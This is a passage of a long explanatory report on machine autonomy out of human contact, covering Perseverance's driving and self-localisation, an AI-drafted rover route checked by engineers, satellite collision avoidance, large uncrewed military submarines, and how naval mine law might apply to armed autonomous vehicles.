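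Perseverance relied on this freedom in the summer of 2023, when it crossed a dense boulder field that the team named Snowdrift Peak. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) gives the straight-line route as 520 metres, but the rover drove 759 metres. Planners had chosen where it should come out, but they couldn't have drawn its path because much of the extra distance came from going around rocks that did not show up in pictures from orbit.

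AutoNav has only navigation autonomy because it never changes the destination. Another program on the rover, AEGIS, has a little mission autonomy. After a long drive, it searches wide-angle pictures for interesting rocks and points an instrument at them without waiting for the scientists. But it can only add a measurement where the rover already is, and can't abandon the route to follow up a discovery.

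### What "90% autonomous" counts

Perseverance is usually reported to have done over 90% of its driving autonomously. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) repeated that figure in October 2026, when the rover passed 45.22 kilometres and took the distance record from its predecessor Opportunity. IEEE Spectrum puts Curiosity's share at about 6.2%.

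The engineers' own papers use the word more loosely than a reader might expect. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, write that AutoNav "evaluated" 88% of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year. Evaluating the ground is different from choosing the path across it. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, spell out which kinds of driving they count:

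- On 75.1% of the distance, the rover mapped the ground and was free to steer around hazards.
- On 15.3%, it mapped the ground but followed the path from Earth regardless of the map.
- On 0.6%, it followed the path from Earth but would have stopped at a hazard.

These add up to 91%. In the second group, the map had no effect on where the rover went. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) updates the figures to December 2025. The rover was free to choose its own path on 75% of 42.3 kilometres. This 75% measures navigation autonomy better than the 90% does, and it is still about twelve times Curiosity's share.

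The share of the driving that AutoNav plans also depends on the route. In the fast drive of 2022, it planned 94.8% of the distance, on ground that people had picked to suit it. For two months in spring 2024 it planned none, because the slopes were steeper than the 16-degree limit in its settings or the rocks were too dense. People had to guide the rover manually, and engineers later loosened the settings.

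In late 2024 the rover met the opposite problem, ground so bland that its cameras found nothing to track. The rover measures its movement by comparing successive pictures, and one 75-metre stretch caused 42% of that method's failures in the mission up to December 2025. After two drives had stopped early, planners turned off the usual safeguard and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They had worked out that the rover could free itself even if its wheels had spun in place for the equivalent of that distance. The rover could not have relaxed this limit by itself, so the change depended on people on Earth who had time to look up the design specifications.

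### Why the rover still had to ask where it was

Small errors in each measurement of the rover's movement add up, and Mars has no satellite positioning system to correct them. JPL writes that on long drives the rover's estimate of its position could be off by as much as 35 metres. The keep-out zones are drawn on a map, so a rover that misjudges its position by that much might drive into one.

NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive* explains how the software compensates by keeping a running estimate of the possible error and enlarging every keep-out zone by that amount. If two craters lie 60 metres apart and the possible error reaches 30 metres, the enlarged zones meet and leave no path between the craters.

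On the third day of a weekend plan in 2022, after driving about 470 metres, the rover came to a gap between two crater rims, found no path that was certain to avoid both zones, and stopped. The planners had predicted this, and Rankin and colleagues count it as a normal outcome. Pre-authorisation worked as it should, because people had approved driving only within certain limits and the rover stopped when it could no longer guarantee staying within them.

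To restart the rover, specialists on Earth matched its panorama to pictures from orbit and sent back its position, which could take a day or more. Vandi Verma, the mission's chief engineer for robotic operations, describes the message as confirmation that the rover is not lost and can safely keep going.

Since 2 February 2026 the rover has been able to find its position on its own, to within about 25 centimetres in two minutes, by matching its panorama to a map from orbit. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, the method was right every time. It runs on a commercial phone processor that the rover carried for communicating with its helicopter. Radiation has damaged the processor's memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only if two runs agree. In the first operational use, one run failed and the next two matched.

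The rover compares its pictures with a map sent up by the team, which Maimone and colleagues describe as covering about one square kilometre. Beyond the map's edge it has nothing to compare them with, and someone still has to mark the soft sand, so JPL goes too far in writing that the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances without calling home". Still, better software has reduced how much control people keep, and they check in less often than they did, although the signal delay is the same.

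### The drives that Claude planned

An AI model, a team of engineers and the rover each made some of the choices in the two drives of December 2025.

Claude planned the route using material the engineers had gathered over years of driving rovers. It studied pictures from orbit and slope data, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a path in ten-metre segments. Anthropic adds that Claude then criticised and revised its own route and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

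The engineers who checked the commands made small changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the drivers divided it more finely because ground-level photographs, which Claude had not had, showed the ripples more clearly. NASA JPL describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", which is true of the first draft but not quite of the version sent to Mars.

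The rover then steered between the waypoints with AutoNav, as usual. Claude ran on Earth and had finished its work before the commands were sent, so it took no part in the driving.

So the delay did not make this use of AI necessary, because planners on Earth had time to draw the route themselves. The engineers used Claude to save labour, and Anthropic reports that they estimated it would halve route-planning time. Two drives, both checked by people, are too few to show how often an unchecked plan would go wrong, but the correction at the ripples suggests the checking was worth doing.

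### When there is no time to ask

A landing spacecraft can't stop and wait for instructions the way a rover on the surface can. In February 2021, Perseverance took about seven minutes to get from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground, and its signals took over eleven minutes to reach Earth. When controllers received word that it had entered the atmosphere, it had already been on the ground for about four minutes.

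During the descent a camera photographed the ground, and a computer matched the pictures to a stored map to locate the craft. It then chose the safest spot within reach. Rankin and colleagues credit this system with a safe landing east of the ripple field, a few kilometres from the ancient river delta the scientists most wanted to visit. People had selected the landing area and marked the hazards on the map months or years before, but the final choice of spot depended on where the wind and the parachute carried the craft, which nobody could know in advance.

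The delay matters less on the Moon, but controllers on Earth still have little time to correct a landing. A lander falling at 40 metres a second drops about 100 metres in the 2.6 seconds a signal takes to travel to Earth and back.

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, needed constant corrections to stay in the air. According to *Lifting and Transport of Martian Dust by the Ingenuity Helicopter Rotor Downwash*, people sent the helicopter a sequence of commands beforehand, and it carried them out using its camera and other sensors. It flew 72 times, though it was meant to fly five times at most.

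NASA's DART probe, which deliberately hit the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022, had to find its target by itself. It was about 11 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal took 74 seconds to make the round trip. At about 6 kilometres a second, the probe moved about 450 kilometres in that time, and the asteroid was only about 160 metres across. The probe's software took over the steering about four hours before impact. People had chosen the asteroid years earlier, so the software had to find that object and could not pick another.

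### Satellites that avoid collisions by themselves

Two satellites in low orbit can approach each other at up to 15 kilometres a second. At that speed, a person who noticed the danger a minute before a collision would have to act while the satellites were still 900 kilometres apart. But warnings usually come days ahead. Radars on the ground track satellites and debris, and the US military predicts close approaches and alerts the operators. A team operating one satellite has time to study the risk, talk to the other operator and decide whether to move.

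That can go wrong even with plenty of notice. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus wind satellite out of the path of one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its on-call operator from seeing later messages about the rising collision risk.

Starlink has since grown to thousands of satellites, and SpaceX has automated the decision to move them. The company sends tracking data to each satellite, which calculates the probability of a collision and moves itself slightly with its thruster if the probability is above a set threshold. SpaceX told the US communications regulator that its satellites had made about 144,000 such manoeuvres between December 2024 and May 2025, which is about one every two minutes.

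No single person could review 144,000 manoeuvres in six months, but a staff could. If each review took ten minutes, the work would take 24,000 hours, or roughly two dozen people full time. Many of the manoeuvres are also precautionary. Operators commonly move a satellite when the chance of a collision reaches one in 10,000, and SpaceX's threshold is far lower. Raising it would mean fewer decisions but more risk. The argument for automation here is that it is cheaper, faster and less likely to miss a message, and the Aeolus case supports it. The argument for automating a Mars landing is stronger, because two dozen extra staff would have made no difference there.

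Automation also makes satellites harder for other operators to predict, because they can move without warning. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites that year, once because China could not tell how the satellite would manoeuvre. The complaint went to states because the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for supervising their companies' spacecraft. Two automated satellites could in principle dodge in the same direction, so operators need to agree on which one gives way. They can do this in advance, even if they never see the individual manoeuvres.

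### Military constellations

In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Blackjack, a project to show that many small, cheap satellites in low orbit could do the work of a few expensive ones. DARPA wanted the constellation to be able to run for 30 days without its operations centre. An onboard system called Pit Boss was to assign tasks to the satellites, process their sensor data and send the results straight to forces on the ground. DARPA planned about 20 satellites but launched only four, in June 2023.

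DARPA wanted the 30 days of autonomy in case an enemy jammed the links or destroyed the operations centre. It also hoped to get information to troops sooner by skipping the processing on the ground. Distance was not a reason, since the delay to these satellites is a few milliseconds. Pit Boss was meant to have mission autonomy but not engagement autonomy because it had no weapons, although its reports could lead someone else to fire one.

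Weapons in orbit would be a harder case. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile defence, later renamed Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. They are meant to hit a missile while its engines are burning, which for a long-range missile lasts about three to five minutes. Detecting the launch, working out the missile's course and getting the interceptor to it would leave a person perhaps a minute to decide. The person would have a working link and time to press a button, but hardly enough time to establish whether the rocket is carrying a warhead or a satellite.

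## What do large uncrewed submarines decide for themselves?

An uncrewed submarine may be out of contact for days or weeks, but most of what it does in that time follows a plan that people wrote before it left. Furgolle concluded this in January 2026 after reviewing the main naval programmes. Today's vehicles are poor at working out what to do when the plan turns out to be wrong.

### From cables to route planning

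In the 1950s the US Office of Naval Research paid the University of Washington to build SPURV, the first underwater drone. The university steered it by sound, without a cable. It could dive to 3,000 metres but ran for only four hours. The university used it to measure the temperature and conductivity of seawater until 1979.

Cable-controlled vehicles took over when the work needed a pilot who could see. The US Navy wanted to recover torpedoes and bombs from the seabed, and in the 1970s and 1980s oil companies began to build offshore fields too deep for divers, who can work down to about 300 metres. A pilot on the ship controlled the vehicle even for delicate work.

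Gliders, which appeared around 1990, have no pilot and follow a planned course. They need little judgement because the open ocean has few obstacles and a temperature reading taken half a kilometre off course is still useful. Better onboard computers then allowed other vehicles to carry out a complex task from a simple instruction and report the results. Newer vehicles also plan their own routes and find their position from the shape of the seabed.

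Furgolle calls large uncrewed submarines mostly pre-programmed, because they react to their surroundings within settings that people chose. A vehicle set to keep 50 metres away from any object will steer round an uncharted wreck without a specific instruction to turn there. But it won't abandon its survey to examine the wreck unless someone wrote an instruction for that case.

Furgolle judges that the move from automation to autonomy has hardly begun and that fully autonomous military use is at a very early stage. A vehicle as capable as a human crew would depend on agentic AI, software that plans and carries out long chains of steps by itself. That software would have to combine data from several kinds of sensor and make decisions in surroundings it can barely perceive. Furgolle thinks a nearer prospect is a vehicle built for one clearly defined task, with software that makes increasingly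 good tactical decisions within that task. Furgolle's example is France's F21 Artemis torpedo.

### Why navies want extra-large vehicles

The US Navy sorted uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) into four sizes in 2004, and Furgolle still uses the scheme. The smallest weigh up to 50 kilograms, and one or two people can carry them. The next two sizes weigh about 250 kilograms and about 1.5 tonnes. The top size includes extra-large UUVs, or XLUUVs, which usually weigh 10 tonnes or more and launch from a pier or a specialised ship.

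Larger uncrewed submarines can travel farther. Doubling every dimension of a vehicle gives it eight times the room for batteries but only about four times the drag, because drag depends mainly on the area of the hull. At the same speed, the bigger vehicle can go roughly twice as far.

Leaving out the crew also frees space, which Martyn points out designers can use for payload or cut to make the vessel smaller and harder to detect. A navy can also send it to places where it wouldn't risk sailors. David Goodrich, who runs the Australian arm of the American defence company Anduril, described this as "the dull, the dirty and the dangerous" at a press conference in the factory where Anduril builds the Ghost Shark submarine, transcribed in the Australian Department of Defence's *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025).

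The range of these vehicles is less clear than the publicity suggests. According to the defence publisher Janes, Ghost Shark derives from Anduril's Dive-XL. RINA's *The extra-large AUV* gives Dive-XL a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles and a "maximum demonstrated range" of 2,000, or about 3,700 kilometres. It also describes a continuous 100-hour voyage in 2024, which Anduril called the longest single mission by a vehicle of its class. Covering 2,000 nautical miles in that time would have required an average speed of 20 knots. Furgolle gives 5 to 10 knots as the usual cruising speed of underwater drones, so the 2,000-mile figure must come from a later voyage or a calculation.

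Anduril's underwater vehicles have together travelled 42,355 kilometres in 6,752 hours, according to RINA, an average of 3.4 knots. At that speed, 2,000 nautical miles would take about 25 days. Company officials told Defense Daily that Ghost Shark would stay at sea for months at a time, so it would have to move more slowly or spend long periods waiting.

Slow vehicles need to start close to where they will work, since a vehicle travelling at 5 knots takes more than eight days to cover 1,000 nautical miles. Furgolle reckons that the need to transport them limits most designs to about 12 metres long, and notes that the cranes on ordinary ships can lift only one or two tonnes. Australia's approach is to ship its vehicle, the Ghost Shark, in a standard container and launch it from a wharf. Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, said that any container near the water in Australia could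 then hold one, so an enemy would have to treat many containers as possible threats.

### Five programmes compared

Most of the sizes in the table below come from Furgolle. Excalibur's length comes from *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (Szondy, 2026), and Ghost Shark's dimensions are those that Army Recognition gives for Dive-XL with one payload section. Orca's possible missions come from *Embracing Underseas Robots* (Frandrup, 2020), a strategy paper by a US Navy commander for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

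| Vehicle | Size | Kind of programme | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (United States) | 10 tonnes or more | Boeing contract, building on an earlier prototype (as of 2020) | Possibly mine countermeasures, attacks on ships and submarines, electronic warfare or strike; the Navy had given no specifics by 2020 |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | About 11 m long and 2 m wide | Fleet in production, with dozens on order | Intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike |
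| Excalibur (Britain) | 12 m, 19 tonnes | Experimental vehicle | Trials, including one with a torpedo |
| AJX002 (China) | About 20 m long and over 1 m wide | Appeared at a military parade in September 2025 | China's UUV projects as a whole cover mine warfare, submarine detection, anti-submarine warfare and research |
| Naval Group demonstrator (France) | 10 tonnes | Demonstrator under a 2024 agreement | Testing for anti-submarine warfare and possible support of nuclear-armed submarines |

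Ghost Shark's size is uncertain because neither the government nor Anduril gave dimensions when they announced the contract. Janes estimated about 6 metres from photographs. Furgolle gives a weight of 3 tonnes, which would put the vehicle far below the study's extra-large class. That is probably the weight of Dive-LD, a smaller Anduril vehicle that the Australian Department of Defence (2022) named as the testbed for the project. The article *Australia Unveils ‘Ghost Shark’ Unmanned Submarine Prototype* lists Dive-LD at 2.8 tons and 5.6 metres. The container gives some indication of Ghost Shark's size. In the official transcript, Conroy calls it a "14-foot" standard container, presumably a slip for 40-foot, and a vehicle 11 metres long would fit in a 40-foot container.

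Little is public about AJX002 beyond its appearance. A cylinder 20 metres long and one metre across would displace about 16 tonnes of seawater, so the vehicle is probably at least as heavy as the French one. China is building larger vehicles, and Furgolle mentions one more than 40 metres long.

*Britain calls in industry for fleet of drone submarines* (Allison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Royal Navy invited companies to register interest in Type 93, an extra-large vehicle to follow Excalibur, before it had set any requirement. That is a normal way to begin a purchase, but nobody outside the navy can yet say how much the vehicle will have to decide alone.

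### What a submerged vehicle must do alone

On any mission, a submerged vehicle must determine its position, avoid collisions, ration its energy, handle faults and identify what its sensors detect.

Satellite navigation signals can't reach a submerged vehicle, so it estimates its position with an inertial navigation system, which measures each acceleration and turn and adds them up. Small errors add up too. A Doppler sonar slows this drift by measuring the vehicle's speed from the change in pitch of sound bounced off the seabed, but the seabed has to be within a few hundred metres. If the remaining error were 0.1% of the distance travelled, the vehicle would be 3.7 kilometres off after 2,000 nautical miles.

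To correct its position, the vehicle can surface for a satellite fix, which exposes it, or measure its distance from acoustic beacons on the seabed, if any have been installed. It can also compare the depth of water beneath it with a map, much as Perseverance compares its panorama with pictures from orbit. Such terrain matching is already in use on modern vehicles. Furgolle expects full autonomy to need a combination of methods, including software that maps unfamiliar ground while working out the vehicle's place on it. The published figures for Dive-XL cover distance and hours, which indicate its endurance but not how accurately it can determine its position.

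A large uncrewed submarine must avoid collisions almost entirely on its own, because other sailors can hardly detect it. Forward-looking sonar can find a rock or a hull, but coming up is the risky moment, since a yacht drifting without an engine makes almost no noise. Admiral Mark Hammond, the chief of Australia's defence force, raised this problem at a press conference (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). He said that AI enables Ghost Shark "to behave much like a crewed submarine" and to put the safety of mariners first.

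Taken literally, Hammond's statement describes the level of autonomy that Furgolle thought distant seven months earlier. Hammond more likely meant only that the vehicle keeps clear of ships as a careful crew would, which is navigation autonomy. The press conference included no test results that would settle the question. AI agents have improved a good deal since January 2026, but the public trials of these five vehicles have not shown an AI agent commanding a submarine. The rules for commercial shipping don't require such a demonstration either. Ojha (2026) notes in *The Silent AI Revolution Beneath the Seas* that the safety code for autonomous ships that came into force in July 2026 is voluntary and excludes naval vessels.

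A large uncrewed submarine has to manage its energy throughout a voyage. The power needed to push a hull through water rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so going from 5 to 10 knots takes about eight times the power and, because the trip takes half as long, about four times the energy per mile. Sonar and computers draw on the same battery. A vehicle making 3.4 knots against a one-knot current covers 29% less ground than its planners assumed, and it may be out of contact, so it has to keep recalculating whether it can still get home. The arithmetic is easy, and people can set the reserve in advance, but the software can't easily judge whether the last stretch of a mission is worth using some of that reserve.

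Faults are harder to handle because nobody is aboard to repair them. When Perseverance has a problem, it can usually stand still until engineers have studied it. A submarine with a leak may have minutes, and surfacing in hostile waters could let the enemy capture it. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand when a vehicle should turn back, surface or give up. Furgolle expects navies to fit devices that help them recover a lost vehicle or that make it destroy itself. Authorising self-destruction in advance is awkward, because a faulty leak sensor could then make the navy lose a sound vehicle.

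The 100-hour voyage is some evidence that Dive-XL is reliable over four days, but little evidence that it is reliable over four weeks. According to Ojha, the Congressional Research Service considers the reliability of propulsion and navigation on long ocean crossings an open question for the US Navy's uncrewed vessels generally.

Classifying contacts is probably the weakest of these abilities. Furgolle reports that software for recognising objects under water lags behind similar software on land and in the air, though it is improving. Sonar images of the seabed show shapes, but finding a submarine usually means listening for low-frequency sound, and the listening array must be much longer than the wavelength to tell where the sound is coming from. At 100 Hz the wavelength in seawater is 15 metres, which is longer than Ghost Shark. An array of 150 metres could narrow the direction to about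 six degrees, but the vehicle would have to tow it. Sending out pulses and listening for echoes works with smaller equipment, but it uses a lot of energy and reveals the vehicle's presence.

### Watching, hunting mines and carrying weapons

Surveillance and mine countermeasures are still the main military uses of underwater drones, according to Furgolle. In 2020 Frandrup listed the same two uses for the US Navy, along with ocean surveys. All three suit a vehicle that mostly follows a plan. To look for mines, it can travel over the seabed in parallel lines while its sonar records what lies below. Mines on the seabed don't move, so people have time to examine the results.

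A programme that France and Britain began in 2010 works this way, combining autonomous vehicles, cable-steered vehicles and clearance divers. People can check a doubtful object before anyone acts on it. A false alarm takes up a diver's afternoon, but a missed mine can sink a ship. Surveillance mistakes are also easier to correct, because a wrong report can prompt a second look.

Armed uncrewed submarines are now being tested. On 13 September 2026 Excalibur fired an American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland. According to Rafidiarimanda's *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (2026), the torpedo was inert and the purpose was to prove the interface between weapon and vehicle, so the trial gives no evidence that Excalibur can find or choose a target. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) called the test historic. Furgolle's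 references include a report of an Indonesian torpedo test from an autonomous submarine in 2025, so the trial was at most a first for AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* interprets the trial as a sign that allied navies want large vehicles for strike as well as surveillance.

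Australia has been open about wanting uncrewed submarines that can carry weapons. Conroy said that the first prototype could do so when he presented it in the Australian Department of Defence's *National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program, Ghost Shark* (2024). In October 2026 the government named sea mines, supply caches and aerial drones among the payloads, in a statement reproduced in Luck's *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026).

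What the vehicle must decide for itself depends on its payload. Delivering supplies or laying mines takes navigation autonomy, and any engagement autonomy is in the mine, as with the Captor. A commander could approve an attack on a port or bridge before the vehicle leaves, since the target doesn't move, although ships and people may enter the area afterward. To hunt a submarine in the open ocean, the vehicle would have to detect a quiet moving target, identify it correctly and, if it couldn't report back, decide whether to fire. Furgolle regards a serious threat of this kind to modern missile submarines as a long-term possibility.

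At the August press conference, a journalist asked Hammond whether Australia would inevitably follow if its enemies took humans out of the loop. Hammond didn't answer the question, saying that wars are a marathon and that Australia should work with its allies. Tanya Monro, the chief defence scientist, called AI "a tool in the hands of the expert and the war fighter". That description fits software that sorts satellite pictures at a headquarters better than it fits an armed submarine that the expert may not hear from for a week.

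### Batteries, maps, capture and cost

Diesel engines and reactors work well in crewed submarines but are mostly too bulky or too dangerous for small uncrewed ones, so most underwater drones use batteries. Lithium-ion cells are cheap and hold a lot of energy for their weight, but Furgolle considers them not quite reliable enough for military use. The US Navy started a project on hydrogen fuel cells in 2023, and other researchers are working on underwater charging stations. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that some people class as a drone, reportedly has a small reactor, but it is 22 metres long and the reactor was probably meant for short bursts rather than long patrols.

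Even a vehicle with plenty of energy needs data about the waters it is entering. Furgolle lists maps of the seabed and currents, and temperature profiles at different depths. Survey ships collect this data slowly, and governments often keep it secret. A navy's vehicles may therefore be able to navigate alone near home but not off a distant coast, unless an ally shares its charts. Small, simple vehicles help collect data for the large ones. Martyn reports that the US Naval Oceanographic Office operates more than 130 gliders that measure conditions in the water.

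In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship took one of those gliders about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines, while the American crew were recovering it. China returned it five days later. Furgolle thinks the episode probably helped Chinese engineers with their own designs. In a case reported in January 2021, Indonesian fishermen netted an unmarked glider, probably a Chinese military one. An XLUUV carrying AI software and weapons holds far more secrets than a glider, and it may be thousands of kilometres from help.

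How much a navy minds losing a vehicle depends on the price. A military glider costs around 250,000 euros. Australia's contract with Anduril is worth A$1.7 billion over five years and covers delivery, maintenance and further development, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). The government says only that the first order is "in the dozens". If that meant 36 vehicles, each would cost about A$47 million with its share of the upkeep and development, which is too much to lose lightly. That cost would also be spread over fewer years than a crewed submarine's. Hammond expects crewed submarines to serve for 30 years and the first Ghost Shark for less, and Furgolle puts the life of a drone at around 15 years.

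Uncrewed submarines also need people on shore to plan missions, repair the vehicles and interpret the data they collect. Furgolle finds that most new manufacturers have concentrated on production, and that the spare parts and repair teams for vehicles far from home don't yet exist. Britain plans to buy part of this work as a service. Under a scheme called Atlantic Net, a contractor would operate underwater vehicles that collect data in the North Atlantic, while the Royal Navy would supervise and interpret the data itself.

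## What does existing law ask of a machine that is out of contact?

Existing law applies to some machines that act out of contact, because navies have used them for more than a century. A contact mine, for example, explodes when a ship touches it. Once the crew that laid it has left, nobody can choose which ship sets it off or stop the explosion.

### One hour for drifting mines

During their war of 1904–05, Russia and Japan laid thousands of mines around Russia's eastern ports. The mines damaged both fleets, and merchant ships were still hitting them after the war. The leading naval powers then wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones. According to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of a London workshop for lawyers, the rising naval powers objected because they wanted to use mines in blockades and to slow pursuers.

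The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), known as Hague Convention VIII, was a compromise that took effect in 1910. In its preamble, the governments concede that they can only restrict these mines, not forbid them. Article I lets states lay unanchored mines, which drift with the current, only if their design makes them harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them" (U.S. State Department text).

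The hour therefore begins when control ends. UNIDIR counts it from deployment instead, and Chatham House counts it from laying in one passage, although it quotes the clause correctly in another. The difference hardly matters for a simple drifting mine, because the crew loses control as soon as the mine is in the water. It would matter for a machine that loses contact later. Suppose a navy launched an armed UUV, exchanged messages with it for two days and then lost contact. If the hour ran from launch, the UUV would have to disarm itself within an hour of launch, while its operators could still command it. Under the actual wording, it would have until an hour after they lost control.

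The convention doesn't cover UUVs, so applying it to them is only an analogy, and the result depends on the meaning of "control", which the delegates left undefined. If it means continuous control, the one-hour limit would start soon after most submerged vehicles left the pier. If supervisory control is enough, a vehicle that checked in every evening might stay armed for months.

The time limit also restricts how far an unanchored mine can drift while armed. On a one-knot current, it drifts one nautical mile in an hour. A UUV moving at 3.4 knots, the average speed of Anduril's underwater vehicles, would cover about 570 nautical miles in a week. Article I sets no one-hour limit for anchored mines, which stay where the navy put them. It only requires that they become harmless as soon as they break loose, and that torpedoes become harmless if they miss. Article III adds that states must do their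 utmost to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time", but doesn't define that time.

Article III also provides for a loss of contact. If a navy stops watching its anchored mines, it must tell shipowners and other governments where the danger zones are, but it may wait until "military exigencies permit", which could be a long time. When the war ends, each state must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

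Hague Convention VIII is formally weak because it applies only if every state in the war has joined it. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that this condition has kept it from strictly applying in any war since 1907. Haines also reads it as not covering influence mines, which react to a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure without touching it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that it does cover them, because "automatic" describes any mine outside the direct control of whoever laid it. The convention's text supports Haines's reading, since it repeatedly refers to contact mines.

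The convention matters more through customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. Chatham House considers the convention binding on all states as custom, while Haines more cautiously finds that it has influenced custom. For newer mines, the workshop's lawyers relied on the general rule that attackers must aim only at military targets, and reasoned that a mine able to tell warships from other ships needn't switch itself off when it breaks loose. On this reasoning, a mine with a better sensor may legally stay active for longer, which is sensible only if the sensor works as well as its makers think.

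### Why CAPTOR caused little alarm

CAPTOR, a moored mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a matching sound signature, has more engagement autonomy than a contact mine because it selects among passing vessels. Haines reads the convention as not covering the mine but still requiring the torpedo to become harmless if it misses. UNIDIR notes that nobody updates the signatures once the mine is in place. Governments that worry about human control over weapons have said little about CAPTOR, and UNIDIR asks whether the mine's limited mobility is one reason.

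Navies have used versions of CAPTOR since 1979 without much international protest. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) consider what this history implies for the law, and they are wary of concluding from it that other countries would accept autonomous weapons in open waters. They note that CAPTOR stays in one place, that it hunts submarines and so gives crews on the surface little to fear, and that it had never killed a noncombatant. They expect opinion to change quickly the first time an autonomous weapon sinks a passenger ship.

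We can't tell from CAPTOR alone which of these facts matters most, because all of them are true of it. Bottom mines, by comparison, lie on the seabed and can detect and attack surface ships by their sound or magnetism, again with no human decision at that moment. States still regard naval mines as lawful weapons, which suggests that staying in one place matters a lot, whatever the target. A navy can mark a fixed mine on a chart, warn ships away from it and come back to collect it.

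Sparrow and Lucas write that one might well regard armed autonomous unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) as sophisticated drifting mines, which would be a reason to prohibit them. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a UUV can at least try to identify its target, while a drifting mine hits whatever it meets. But the two could affect shipping in similar ways. States restrict drifting mines, even though the chance that any one ship will strike a particular mine is tiny, because ships need to be able to sail without fear of them. Shipping companies might also avoid waters where armed UUVs patrol, even if the UUVs almost never made a mistake. Sparrow and Lucas nevertheless expect states to permit these weapons, as they eventually permitted submarines.

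### Vessel or weapon?

The law of war at sea mostly concerns vessels and the people who command them, but it also has rules for weapons. Whether an uncrewed submarine counts as a vessel or a weapon affects what it must be able to do when nobody can reach it.

| Situation | If it is a vessel | If it is a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy sailors are in the water after an attack | It must help them if it can do so safely | Probably no duty, as with a cruise missile |
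| The target surrenders after launch | Attacking it would be a war crime | Hitting it would be a tragedy but not a crime, if the person who launched the weapon didn't know |
| It crosses the high seas | It may do so if it keeps a proper lookout and avoids collisions | It may resemble a drifting mine |
| It stays out of contact for a long time | No fixed limit | The 1907 convention is a precedent for one |

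A navy might be tempted to call the machine a vessel or a weapon depending on the occasion, since a vessel may travel freely on the high seas and a weapon has no duty to rescue anyone.

According to Sparrow and Lucas, lawyers were coming to agree by 2016 that large autonomous craft are vessels in their own right, while a remotely piloted craft may count as an extension of the ship that steers it. Oddly, this means a UUV may be legally part of a crewed ship while it is on a cable, but more like a ship itself when it runs alone for a month. It would then have a ship's duties while nobody could carry them out.

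The duty of rescue is the most awkward of these. Sailors must help people lost at sea, including enemies, when they have the means and can do so without endangering their own vessel and crew. An uncrewed vessel has no crew to endanger, so exempting it is harder to justify. But if its designers gave it no means of rescue, it may have no duty at all, which gives navies a reason to leave the equipment out. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a large armed vehicle could carry inflatable rafts or an emergency beacon to summon other ships. A beacon could also reveal the vehicle's position, so they expect navies to resist, and other countries to have little sympathy with putting a machine's safety above drowning people.

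If an uncrewed submarine counts as a weapon, the person who launches it is responsible for it, and the decision to launch must remain defensible for as long as the weapon runs. A torpedo runs so briefly that circumstances have little time to change. Sparrow and Lucas write that a delay of days rather than hours between launch and attack might shake the conviction that such a weapon is discriminating enough to be ethical. A commander can judge which ships are likely to be in an area a few hours after launch, but not which of them will have surrendered several days later.

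Some duties apply under either label. Sparrow and Lucas cite one lawyer who would require a UUV to travel on the surface and show lights in a foreign country's territorial waters, and another who thinks a submerged foreign UUV there might justify armed force. They add that other governments may find uncrewed craft more threatening than crewed ones, since a navy risks less by sending an uncrewed craft somewhere dangerous.

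### Checking before an attack

The San Remo Manual of 1994, an expert summary of the law of naval warfare, calls on attackers to take "all feasible measures" to find out whether a target is military. The commander of a crewed submarine can reasonably decline to surface for a better look, because surfacing might get the crew killed. Since an uncrewed submarine has no crew to endanger, Sparrow and Lucas reason that the law might expect more of it, such as releasing sensor buoys, using active sonar, surfacing, or waiting for a person to approve the attack. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that any fully autonomous attack is unethical.

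The duty to take feasible precautions comes closer than any other rule of naval warfare to requiring a communications link, and how close depends on what counts as feasible. Sparrow and Lucas give two arguments a navy could make against such a requirement. The first is that precautions likely to destroy the vehicle aren't feasible, even with nobody aboard. The second is that other people's lives depend on the vehicle finishing its mission. The second argument seems better. The risk of losing a machine worth tens of millions of dollars is a poor reason to fire at an unidentified ship, but a patrol that protects a convoy may matter more than the machine.

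Distance alone would rarely make contact infeasible, because the navy will often be able to communicate with the machine but prefer silence. Lawyers can consider military reasons for silence when deciding what is feasible, but the navy would have to give those reasons.

Sparrow and Lucas think that if robots can learn to tell military from civilian targets anywhere, they will do so at sea. There are fewer ships than there are people on land, warships look and sound different from merchant ships, and civilian submarines are few and mostly work around oil rigs and cables. They still find four situations hard:

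- A warship may belong to a neutral country and closely resemble an enemy's.
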